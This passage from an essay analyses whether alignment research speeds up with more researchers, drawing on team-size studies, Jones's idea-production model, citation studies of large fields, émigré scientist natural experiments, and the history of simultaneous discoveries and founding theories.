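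The software and laboratory studies are easier to compare if each exponent becomes an answer to the same question.

| Study | Measure of output | Total output when the team doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | Commits in five days | × 2.5 |
| Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer | Characters changed per week | × 1.1 |
| Gote and colleagues | Several measures of code changed | × 1.4 to 1.6 |
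| Cook and colleagues | Papers in five years | × 1.5 |

Total output rises with team size in every row, so none of these studies found teams large enough that adding people reduced output, as happens past the peak in the 2% model. This doesn't refute Brooks, because the studies compare teams of different sizes and don't isolate the months after a late project adds people. Successful projects and laboratories also attract more people, which makes size look more useful than it is.

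The evidence from other fields of biomedical research is no clearer. The literature review *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* includes twelve studies of research teams that reached either one overall conclusion about returns to team size or none. Three found increasing returns, three found constant returns, three found diminishing returns, and two found that returns rise and then fall. One was unclear.

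### Do newcomers slow down alignment research?

People in the alignment field make a version of Brooks's second complaint, that newcomers take up the attention of the researchers most likely to make progress. In one online discussion about growing the field to 10,000 people, a participant who interviews leading researchers said that many of them were busy with newcomers. They often told him that their research environment had worsened as it filled with people with less context, though he added that not everyone said so.

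This is second-hand testimony, from a time when another participant estimated that the field had about 150 researchers. It deserves some weight, because senior researchers know how they spend their days. But they notice the burden of newcomers immediately and may miss benefits that come later or in someone else's project. Testing the complaint would require knowing how much senior researchers produced before and after they took on newcomers, and how much the newcomers went on to produce.

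Whether training newcomers is worthwhile also depends on how much time is left. Suppose a newcomer takes up a fifth of a senior researcher's time for a year and produces nothing, then does half as much work as the senior researcher from then on. The field recovers the lost time within five months of the second year. Training the newcomer is therefore well worth it if AGI is ten years away, but a pure loss if it is one year away. In a field that doubles every year, half the members are always newcomers, so senior people could be right that they have never been so distracted, even if the growth is worthwhile.

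Another participant replied that 10,000 people could work in hundreds of organisations, with each person dealing with no more colleagues than before. This modular answer to Brooks avoids most of the communication overhead, because a field isn't a single team. It helps less with training, since each new organisation needs someone able to lead research. It also works less well where researchers disagree about what the problem is, because people in different groups may have to keep reworking each other's ideas, like the developers who edit other people's code.

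These costs are different from serial depth. In the 2% model, a team of fifty gets thirteen times as much done if half its members leave. If the problem is serial depth, their leaving changes nothing, as long as enough people remain to work on the steps that can start. Earlier hiring, smaller teams and better documentation reduce coordination overhead but don't shorten a chain of insights.

Mentoring newcomers can delay work that has to be done in sequence. Suppose one of Soares's four 25-year pieces of work depends on a single researcher, who spends a fifth of each week on newcomers. The piece now takes a little over 31 years. The newcomers may produce far more in total than their mentor gave up, but they don't make up the six-year delay unless they can take over part of that piece.

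## Does a research field speed up in proportion to its size?

A field made up of many separate teams escapes most coordination costs, but it can still waste effort. Several groups may unknowingly work on the same problem, and once researchers have solved the easier problems, the remaining ones may take longer. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, separated these two effects in an equation that economists still use:

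rate of new ideas = δ · L^λ · A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas they have found so far, and the rate of new ideas is how fast A grows. The constant δ sets the overall pace, so the same equation can fit fast or slow fields.

The duplication parameter, λ, measures how much faster a field finds ideas when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast, and if it is 0, extra researchers make no difference. For values in between, some of the extra effort is wasted, for example when several laboratories race for the same patent. Economists call this "stepping on toes". In practice, λ also includes other losses, such as from newcomers being less able on average than the people already in the field.

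The other exponent, φ, measures how past discoveries affect later ones. It is positive if earlier ideas make new ones easier to find, as a new instrument or theorem often does, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ideas, leaving only hard ones. A field can have a favorable value of one exponent and an unfavorable value of the other.

λ matters most to someone with a deadline. Suppose a field solves its problem when A reaches a certain level, and the number of researchers stays constant until then. If λ is 0.5, a field with four times as many researchers progresses twice as fast at every level of A, so it solves the problem in half the time. φ affects how long the problem takes, but the proportion of that time saved by a given increase in researchers depends only on λ.

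| λ | Pace with four times the researchers | Researchers needed to halve the time | Total researcher-years if the time halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 4 | × 2 | unchanged |
| 0.75 | × 2.8 | × 2.5 | × 1.3 |
| 0.5 | × 2 | × 4 | × 2 |
| 0.2 | × 1.3 | × 32 | × 16 |
| 0 | unchanged | no number is enough | – |

Jones was correcting an earlier model by the economist Paul Romer, in which λ and φ both equal 1, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Jones argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this. If φ is below 1, extra researchers speed growth up at first, but the growth rate falls back as ideas accumulate. In the long run, the stock of ideas grows at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of the research workforce. For instance, if λ is 0.5, φ is 0 and the workforce grows 4% a year, the stock of ideas grows 2% a year.

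### How large is λ?

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates of λ, the exponent on research effort, from earlier studies, several of which measure new ideas by counting patents. The estimates range from 0.10 to 0.85, though most are below 0.5. At 0.10, quadrupling the number of researchers would speed up research by only 15%, while at 0.85 it would make research 3.2 times as fast. Estimates of the exponent on existing knowledge range from 0.02 to 1.44. With any value above 1, a fixed number of researchers would make knowledge grow at an ever faster rate, without limit, so the highest estimates can't hold for long.

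*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of the methods economists use, cites Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves's statistical summary of many such studies, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. A companion summary found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas. On these averages, duplication is a bigger problem than ideas running out.

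Other evidence seems to show the opposite. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results in a range of industries, products and firms. It defines research productivity as growth divided by the effective number of researchers. Keeping chip density doubling at the pace of Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of the data as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, the paper estimates that research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while economic growth had not sped up.

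They blamed increasing difficulty, but their figures can't distinguish this from duplicated work. Suppose chip density doubled every two years for 44 years while the number of researchers grew 18-fold. If λ is 1, the extra researchers should have made doublings come 18 times as fast, so each doubling must have become 18 times as hard. If λ is lower, the extra researchers contributed less, and doublings need not have become so much harder.

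| λ | Speed-up from 18 times the researchers, taken alone | How much harder a doubling became | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 18 | × 18 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | × 8.7 | × 8.7 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | × 4.2 | × 4.2 | 0.91 |
| 0 | none | no harder | 1 |

Every row fits the history equally well. (The values of φ are positive even though doublings got harder, because each doubling requires twice as much improvement as the last.) A steady trend determines only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which is about 5.3 in every row where λ is above 0. Estimating λ itself requires a period when the number of researchers changed suddenly but the stock of ideas did not.

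In a related criticism, the agricultural economists Julian Alston and Philip Pardey point out in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (2022) that the conclusion rests on a specific model in which growth is proportional to the number of researchers. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, also rejects the conclusion. Industry-level productivity can stagnate because firms fail to adopt good ideas, and this would look the same in the data as a shortage of ideas.

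Research effort is also hard to measure because the result depends on whom one counts. Erdil and colleagues give the example of computer chess, where one could count only the developers of the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field these counts can grow at very different rates, because the narrow one starts from almost nothing. In alignment, one could similarly count a few specialists or the much larger number of people who work on making AI models reliable.

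Spending is no easier to use as a measure of research effort, because a surge of money partly raises salaries instead of hiring people. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. This reflects how little the data can show and isn't evidence that λ is 0. Jones later wrote of the kind of equation he used that "we have little reason to believe that it is correct". Any single value of λ for alignment is therefore a guess, and a planner should check whether a decision still looks good at both 0.2 and 0.75.

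### Do large fields get stuck?

Patent counts and productivity measures may not capture whether more people produce more of the ideas that change a field's direction, which is what matters most to Yudkowsky and Soares. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for such changes in 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared years when a subject had few new papers with years when it had many.

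"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" (Chu and Evans, 2021) found that large fields keep citing the same papers. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers correlates at only 0.25 with the next year's ranking. With 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers collected 8.6% of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they collected 16.7%.

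Chu and Evans have two explanations. People who can't read everything judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, which discourages authors from straying far from those papers. New ideas also compete for attention, so none becomes widely known. In small fields, a successful paper published in 1980 typically took nine years to join the most-cited 0.1%, as readers gradually found it through other papers. In the largest fields, the few papers that succeeded typically did so in under a year, and papers that started slowly seldom succeeded.

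Chu and Evans also measured how "disruptive" each paper was, on a scale from −1 to 1. The idea is that when a paper replaces earlier work, people stop citing that earlier work. The score is an average over all later papers that cite the paper or anything in its reference list. A later paper counts as +1 if it cites the paper but none of its references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, 49% of papers score above zero, compared with 13% in a field with 100,000.

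The number of highly disruptive papers (the top 5% of scores) can hold steady or rise even as their share falls. Multiplying each share by the field's size gives a rough count.

| Papers a year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The first tenfold increase in field size gives about four times as many highly disruptive papers, and the second gives only 1.7 times as many. These correspond to exponents of roughly 0.6 and 0.2. The exponents aren't estimates of λ, because they are based on counts of papers, not researchers, but they suggest that larger fields still produce more new directions, with quickly diminishing returns.

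It is uncertain whether a field's growth causes its list of famous papers to stabilize. In their supplementary analysis, Chu and Evans consider whether the cause could instead be the field's age. A new field may try many directions until it settles on a productive set of ideas, which then attracts more people. In that case, the field's paradigm would explain both the stable list and the growth. They found that size still mattered after they allowed for the passage of time, but they couldn't rule out other explanations. Many alignment researchers regard their field as pre-paradigmatic, so a stable core of ideas might even be an improvement, if they are the right ideas.

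Team size also matters. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied the same kind of score to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. Small teams more often opened new directions, while large teams more often built on recent ideas. Most of the difference remained when they compared the same person working in teams of different sizes, so it isn't simply that more original people prefer small teams. The finding is more about how a field grows than how large it is, since a field could triple by adding small teams without scoring lower on this measure.

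For *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They found that the average disruptiveness score of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad area of science. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, even though science grew enormously. If we take that at face value, λ for the most original work is close to 0.

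But the score has a serious flaw. A paper with no references in the database automatically gets the highest possible score once somebody cites it, because no later paper can be counted as citing its references. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that such records, which are more common for older work, account for the reported decline. Other critics pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, which lowers scores because later papers are more likely to cite something on a long list. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a significant decline remains when they leave out papers without references.

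The size of the decline is therefore in doubt, and it is too weak a basis for concluding that λ is near 0. The criticism may also apply to Chu and Evans's disruption figures, since small fields are more common in the early years of the data. It doesn't affect their findings about the most-cited papers, because those findings don't use the disruption score.

### What happened when foreign scientists arrived suddenly?

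Political upheavals have twice sent a group of established scientists to a new country for reasons unrelated to the state of their field there, which is close to the experiment that would measure λ. The more recent group were mathematicians, whose work resembles the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares consider serial.

For most of the Soviet period, the government restricted contact with Western mathematicians, and the two communities specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its mathematicians emigrated, including 336 to the United States, where more than 29,000 mathematicians had been active. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) could therefore compare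 Americans who worked on the newcomers' subjects with those who did not.

The newcomers were exceptionally good. Between 1992 and 2008, the average émigré in the United States published 20 more papers than the average American mathematician. The émigrés also brought ideas that Americans had missed. In 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* that he expected a Soviet visitor to help him solve a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. The share of American citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled.

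Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total output of American mathematics grew much after Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States. The émigrés' output roughly made up for the losses among Americans whose research overlapped most with the Soviet work. Those Americans published less than their earlier careers would have predicted. They were also less likely to write an outstanding paper and more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing.

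This looks like a λ near 0 for theorists, but Borjas and Doran attribute much of it to competition for a limited number of jobs and limited space in journals. In 1991, unemployment among new mathematics PhDs in the United States reached 12%, while people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13% of newly hired faculty. If universities hire a Soviet mathematician in place of an American one, the number of working mathematicians hardly changes. The study therefore shows the effect of adding researchers without adding posts. Alignment funders can pay for new posts, which removes one of the limits, but they can't as easily get more attention from the few experts able to recognise an important new idea.

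The émigrés affected students differently from colleagues. Their own students had more productive careers than other students at the same institutions, but students whose American supervisors worked on Soviet-style topics lost more than the émigrés' students gained. Fabian Waldinger, whom Borjas and Doran also cite, found that when eminent scientists left Nazi Germany, their doctoral students suffered but their colleagues did not publish less. If this holds more widely, a field gains more from adding someone who can train others than from adding another peer, at least while it has students to train.

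After the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scholars from universities in 1933, some of the chemists among them moved to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger, 2014) compared American patents in the émigrés' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. In this case, by contrast, patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields.

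However, they found that the émigrés increased invention by attracting new people to their fields, not by making existing inventors more productive. In both studies, the newcomers did little to help people already in the field, who gained little in chemistry and lost out in mathematics. The difference was that chemical research could take on more inventors and file more patents, while mathematics had a roughly fixed number of university jobs.

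Neither study gives a value for λ. If the number of inventors in the émigrés' fields also rose by 31%, λ would be 1, and if it rose by 60%, λ would be a little under 0.6. Some of the new inventors may also have moved from other fields, which would make the gain to chemistry as a whole smaller. Patents are evidence of useful inventions, which are fairly different from new theoretical frameworks.

### Is a low λ the same as a minimum time?

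If λ is well below 1 for alignment, hiring would be an expensive way to save time. That alone wouldn't be enough to support Soares's argument, because a large enough field can finish as fast as one likes as long as λ is above 0. If a problem takes 100 people 50 years and λ is 0.5, then 10,000 people take 5 years and a million take 6 months. If the same problem also has a serial depth of 25 years, both 10,000 people and a million people take 25 years.

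Jones's equation treats knowledge as a single quantity, A. Through φ, later ideas can depend on how many earlier ones there are, but not on which ones. The equation therefore leaves out the years a researcher may need to absorb a particular result before taking the next step. That makes sense for an economy, where one improvement can often replace another, but less sense for a problem that requires one specific theorem. It also seems implausible that a million people could finish a 50-year problem in six months, which suggests that λ can't stay constant at every size.

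If research takes some minimum time regardless of the number of researchers, λ would fall as the field grows. For example, under Amdahl's law with a serial share of 10%, an early estimate of λ would overstate how much adding researchers speeds up a larger field.

| Growth in the number of people | Speed-up from that growth | λ an economist would estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | × 5.3 | 0.72 |
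| 10 to 100 | × 1.7 | 0.24 |
| 100 to 1,000 | × 1.08 | 0.03 |

Extrapolating from the first stage with a constant λ would predict that a thousand people work about 145 times as fast as one, but the true figure is 9.9. So good returns to hiring in a small field don't refute Soares, since the floor may not matter yet. Poor returns in a large field don't prove him right either, because duplication or a shortage of jobs can produce them without any chain of insights. The same uncertainty applies, on a much larger scale, to any limit on how much AI agents can usefully do in parallel.

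Until a floor starts to matter, a small field can offset diminishing returns with fewer extra people than a large one. If λ is 0.5, a field of 100 people can halve its remaining time by recruiting 300 more, whereas a field of 100,000 would need another 300,000.

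## What do simultaneous discoveries show about the order of ideas?

Counts of papers and patents can show that a field gains less and less from hiring, but they can't show whether its researchers are waiting for a step that nobody can take yet. A more direct clue is that people who don't know about each other's work often make the same discovery at about the same time. Sociologists call these cases multiple discoveries, or multiples. In 1858 Charles Darwin was still writing up his theory of natural selection when he received a letter from Alfred Russel Wallace proposing the same idea. The website Generalist Academy (2019) describes this case and that of the telephone, for which Elisha Gray and Alexander Bell submitted their patents on the same day.

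Working out natural selection takes no instruments or advanced mathematics, yet people bred animals for thousands of years without doing so. Because Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace then reached the idea independently, something it depends on had probably only recently become available. Both had read Thomas Malthus on how populations outgrow their food, and both had travelled widely enough to compare species in distant places. If earlier naturalists lacked this knowledge, a hundred more of them in 1700 would have achieved little. If alignment is similar, researchers who join before the necessary ideas and evidence are available will also have to wait.

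### The catalogues

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. At least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

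The sociologist Robert Merton examined 264 multiples in a 1961 paper. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", a line quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. On this view, when a discovery has only one discoverer, the usual explanation is that the others heard the news and stopped. The historian John Hedley Brooke recounts that Merton pointed to scientists' concern with being first as evidence, since people race only if they expect somebody else to get there. Merton's claim is hard to refute, because a discovery with a single finder counts as one that would have had more.

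Merton (1963) was more careful about what follows for policy. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he accepted that discoveries become "inevitable" only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others tried to solve the same problem and failed. So a multiple discovery doesn't show how many researchers are needed to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton warned that if funders cut the number to one or two, the discovery might not be inevitable.

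### Energy conservation

Thomas Kuhn studied one case closely in *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959). He named twelve people who, mostly between 1830 and 1850, reached some essential part of the principle that energy changes form but is never created or destroyed. Kipnis (2014), in *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, sets out Kuhn's three groups of four:

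- Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz stated the general idea between 1842 and 1847 and applied it with numbers.
- Carnot, Séguin, Holtzmann and Hirn were convinced that heat and work are interchangeable, and calculated the rate of exchange.
- Mohr, Grove, Faraday and Liebig described a single "force" that appears in electrical, thermal and other forms.

Kuhn attributed the timing to several conditions that were present by then but not earlier. Experimenters had found many processes that convert one kind of power into another, engineers were concerned with engines, and a German school of philosophy called *Naturphilosophie* encouraged people to look for unity in nature. This is the most persuasive form of the prerequisite argument because it names the prerequisites.

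However, the twelve may not have been very independent. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a history-of-science conference in July 2026, expands the list to twenty people and finds that virtually all of them had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. The paper also gives a different set of triggers, including the growing acceptance that heat is a motion of molecules. So historians can agree that the time was ripe and still disagree about why, even with the whole record available.

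It is also unclear whether the twelve discovered the same thing. Kipnis describes one historian who counted only four discoverers and another who added three names to Kuhn's list. The count depends on whether a discoverer needs a general principle, a number or both. Bowler and Morus (2020) put the span of the discoveries at about thirty years, so they were only loosely simultaneous.

The order of events is also a problem for the prerequisite argument. Before he died in 1832, Carnot calculated a rate of exchange between heat and work similar to the one Mayer published in 1842, but Carnot's result became public only in 1878. The next person on Kuhn's list to calculate one was Séguin, in 1839. Whatever the calculation required was therefore available at least seven years before Séguin made it, and if more people had worked on the problem in the 1830s, someone might have made it sooner.

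The earlier catalogues have the same problems on a larger scale. Ogburn and Thomas credit the steamboat to five people, including Jouffroy, whose boat ran in 1783, and Fulton, whose boat ran in 1807. Merton counted a discovery as a multiple even when the second person unknowingly repeated it years later. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, wrote in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that critics had "pilloried" Ogburn and Thomas's 1922 list for being imprecise about what counts as the same idea.

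### How many multiples would chance produce?

Even if every case on the lists were genuine, the number of cases might not mean much. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each pick one at random, without knowing what the others have picked. The chance that nobody picks a given apple is (999/1,000)^1,000, or about 0.368, so about 368 apples go unpicked, 368 are picked by one person and 264 by more than one. Multiples are therefore common even though no apple is riper than the others.

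Merton's 264 cases happen to match this total, but the total depends on the size of the orchard, so the test is whether the proportions match.

| Number of finders | Apples in Price's model | Discoveries on Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not listed |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The fit is good except at the bottom, where Merton has far more cases than chance predicts. Some ideas may have been easier to find or more attractive to look for, or the count may have been too loose.

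The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton extended this work in 1979 with a list of 579 multiples. His counts are consistent with a random process in which each idea has about 0.8 discoverers on average. Such a process leaves 45% of the available ideas with no discoverer, 36% with one and 19% with several. Simonton took this as evidence that discoveries are not inevitable, since an idea that is ready to be found should seldom be missed. But the data don't include ideas that nobody found, and different chance models can predict the same mix of doubles and triples and still predict different numbers of missed ideas.

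Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that the random model leaves out communication. Price's model treats scientists as blindfolded pickers, but real scientists read journals, and most of them drop a problem once somebody else has solved it. Each discovery therefore makes a duplicate less likely.

Price's model also leaves out time. If an apple came within reach only after someone had picked the one below it, and people chose at random among those they could reach, the model would still give roughly the same mix of singles and doubles. Price's argument therefore shows that frequent multiples don't prove that ideas come in a fixed order, but it doesn't rule out such an order.

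### Multiples as a measure of waste

In the same orchard, a thousand people bring back only 632 different apples, because the other 368 picks are wasted on duplicates. Doubling the number of people raises the harvest to 865 different apples, a gain of 37%.

| Pickers | Different apples found | Share of these with more than one finder | Gain from doubling the pickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 2.5% | 95% |
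| 1,000 | 632 | 42% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 865 | 69% | 14% |

So if multiples are rare in a field, duplication isn't what makes extra people unproductive. We can't learn how rare they are from the catalogues, because Ogburn, Thomas and Merton set out to collect multiples and ignored discoveries made only once. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews studies that tried to count both.

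Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, and 1.2% said somebody had already anticipated their current project. If they were halfway through on average, this implies a rate of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit each protein model in a shared database before publication, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of proteins. A study of evolutionary medicine found that 5.6% of lasting new technical terms had appeared in more than one paper in their first year, though Clancy thinks this is an overestimate. Among US patents, formal disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of successful applications.

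At 2% to 3%, most fields are near the top row of the table, where doubling the number of people nearly doubles the number of findings. This doesn't fit easily with economists' estimates of λ below 0.5. The gap may be because λ also includes losses other than duplication, or because teams that learn they have lost a race often publish nothing, so their duplicated work isn't counted.

Clancy also concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people can tell will be big. This matters for alignment, where the worry is about a few central insights. If everyone agrees which problem comes next, many researchers will work on it at once, and the duplication for that step could be much closer to the second row than the first.

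Duplicates still have some value. Merton pointed out that scientists often publish discoveries that nobody notices, and several independent versions have a better chance of being noticed. They also help confirm the result. Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, showed that where a discovery is made can affect its influence. He wrote a program to find papers that others regularly cite side by side, on the theory that they report the same finding, and identified 578 simultaneous discoveries. In 39 of these, university and company researchers had both made the discovery, and the company versions had more effect on later technology. Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, published a larger dataset, which Clancy puts at 10,927 pairs. Bikard uses the pairs much as psychologists use human twins, to separate the effect of an idea from the effect of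 its surroundings.

### Discoveries made ahead of their time

Clancy calculates that if the chance of somebody else publishing an idea is 2% to 3% a year, an idea that its discoverer abandons has a 54% to 67% chance of remaining unpublished 20 years later. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance is the same for important ideas as for others and stays constant, although it may rise as researchers discover related ideas. Still, the result suggests that much of what researchers could find at a given time goes undiscovered for decades.

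If ideas had to come in one order, groups of scientists who lost contact with each other should keep finding the same ones. Clancy describes a study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger of the First World War, when scientists on each side largely stopped seeing the other side's journals. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematicians also specialised in different subjects during the Cold War. So there seem to be many possible next steps at any one time, and which ones people take depends partly on whom they talk to.

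In *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) asked for discoveries that "nobody else was anywhere close to figuring out", because he thought a researcher who hopes to make a difference should copy those. The answers included general relativity, Claude Shannon's information theory, and Barbara McClintock's finding in the 1940s that some genes move around the chromosome. Most geneticists dismissed McClintock's finding until molecular biologists confirmed it in the 1960s and 1970s, and she could continue only because the Carnegie Institution had given her a permanent post.

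One reply in Wentworth's collection objected that a singular discovery is hard to verify, since publication normally stops anyone else from making it. Neglected discoveries are the exception. Several scientists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance decades after him, so he seems to have made little difference, even though he was far ahead. Some discoveries are also classed as both singular and simultaneous. Generalist Academy lists continental drift as a simultaneous discovery, while a contributor to Wentworth's collection calls Alfred Wegener's version decades ahead of its time. Another contributor cites Peter Bowler's argument that without Darwin, natural selection would have come rather late, even though Alfred Russel Wallace also thought of it.

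Discoveries that stayed hidden or unnoticed are the most useful evidence here, because other researchers kept working without the answer. The time until someone else made the same discovery shows how long the idea had been within reach.

| Discovery | Early finder | Next independent finder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of exchange between heat and work | Carnot, by 1832 | Séguin, 1839 | 7 years or more |
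| Natural selection | Darwin, about 1838 | Wallace, 1858 | about 20 years |
| Laws of inheritance | Mendel, 1866 | Several botanists, 1900 | 34 years |
| Galois's theory of equations | Galois, by 1832 | Nobody before its publication in 1846 | 14 years or more |

These four cases are famous, and people tend to remember the long gaps. The early finders may also have been unusually able. Merton thought that a scientific genius does the work of many less talented scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. If he was right, a larger field could have closed some of these gaps without another scientist as able as Darwin.

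### What the gap between discoverers measures

Suppose ten groups are working on the same problem. Each needs five years of preparation that nobody can hurry, then succeeds at random, at an average rate of once in ten years. On average, the first group succeeds after six years and the second about 1.1 years later. With twenty groups, the first success comes after five and a half years, so doubling the number of groups saves six months. If the preparation takes 25 years instead of five, the first of the ten groups succeeds after 26 years, but the gap between the first two successes is still 1.1 years.

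The gap therefore reflects only the part of the wait that depends on luck, which is the part that adding researchers can shorten. If the gap is short, adding researchers can't save much time at that step, as the argument from multiples supposes. But the gap doesn't show how long the preparation took or whether it could have been faster.

The gaps between published discoveries are also shorter than they would have been if news of the first hadn't spread. Suppose the groups together had only a 2.5% chance of success a year, so that the average wait was 40 years, and news of a success took a year to reach everyone. Any independent second discovery would still come within a year of the first, because after that everyone would know the answer. In the hidden cases, where the news didn't arrive, the gaps were much longer.

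A multiple is still some evidence about when a particular idea came within reach, if we choose the idea before checking how many people discovered it. In this example, the chance of a second discovery within the year is 2.5%. If other groups would succeed once a year on average, the chance is 63%, about 25 times as high. When James Maynard and Terence Tao independently found the same method for studying gaps between prime numbers in 2013, it was reasonable to conclude that the method had recently come within reach. If three alignment groups publish the same technique in the same month, its prerequisites were probably in place, and two of the groups could probably have done more good by working on something else.

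Even short waits add up when discoveries have to come in order. One contributor to Wentworth's collection noted that making one such discovery a year early brings every later one forward by a year. Suppose a chain has twenty discoveries, each made on average a year after it comes within reach. If that wait is a matter of luck, doubling the number of researchers would cut it to six months and finish the chain ten years sooner. If a year is how long anyone needs to think the step through, doubling the number would save no time. Simultaneous discoveries could occur at every step in either case.

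## How many people, over how long, produced past founding theories?

Most simultaneous discoveries concern single ideas, but a pre-paradigmatic field lacks a whole framework. Thomas Kuhn, the historian who studied the discoverers of energy conservation, gave the best-known account of how a science gets its first framework. It is in *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*.

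One of Kuhn's examples is electricity, which in the first half of the eighteenth century had almost as many theories as leading experimenters. One group took attraction and friction as fundamental and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic, and others thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. Each group could explain the effects it had started from but had trouble with the rest. Most of the experimenters read each other's work, but they had no common starting point. Kuhn thought this was typical of early sciences, in which each writer rebuilds the subject from its foundations and argues with rival schools as much as he studies nature.

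Without a theory, all facts seem equally relevant, and people collect whatever is easy to find. Almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. Electrical repulsion caused this, but observers thought it was a mechanical effect.

One of the schools thought electricity was a fluid, so several of its members tried to bottle it, and in the 1740s at least two people independently developed the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's account of the jar won over most electricians, although his theory never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Electricians could then stop arguing about fundamentals, agree on which experiments were worth doing and build special equipment for them.

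These steps seem to happen in order. A school needs a theory to know what to look for, then it has to find something as revealing as the Leyden jar, and then someone has to explain the finding well enough to convert the other schools. Only after that can many people divide up the work. Before Franklin, ten times as many electricians might mostly have produced more theories.

But Kuhn doesn't say that any of these steps has a minimum length. More electricians might have formed more schools, with a better chance that one would concentrate on the right part of the subject. He also exempts fields such as biochemistry, which formed when people divided and recombined specialties that were already mature. Alignment might be able to form in a similar way from machine learning, statistics and control theory, in which case it would not have to start where the electricians did.

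### Four theories

The histories of four theories give some idea of how long the steps take. Of these, only information theory is close to being a first paradigm in Kuhn's sense. General relativity, quantum mechanics and plate tectonics replaced frameworks that researchers already shared, which Kuhn considered a different kind of change.

**General relativity.** In 1907, while working at the Swiss patent office, Albert Einstein realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. He published nothing more on gravity until 1911, and worked mostly on quantum theory. By 1912 he thought that gravity was the curvature of space and time, but he didn't know the mathematics of curved spaces. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, pointed him to work on them that Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita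 had published about a decade earlier.

Einstein's notebook from the following months contains equations very close to the final ones. He rejected them, mainly because he thought they couldn't reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity, and spent more than two years on a different theory. He returned to the earlier approach in November 1915 and finished within weeks. David Hilbert, a leading mathematician who had heard him lecture that summer, submitted his own version five days before Einstein presented the final equations. Historians disagree about how complete Hilbert's first draft was.

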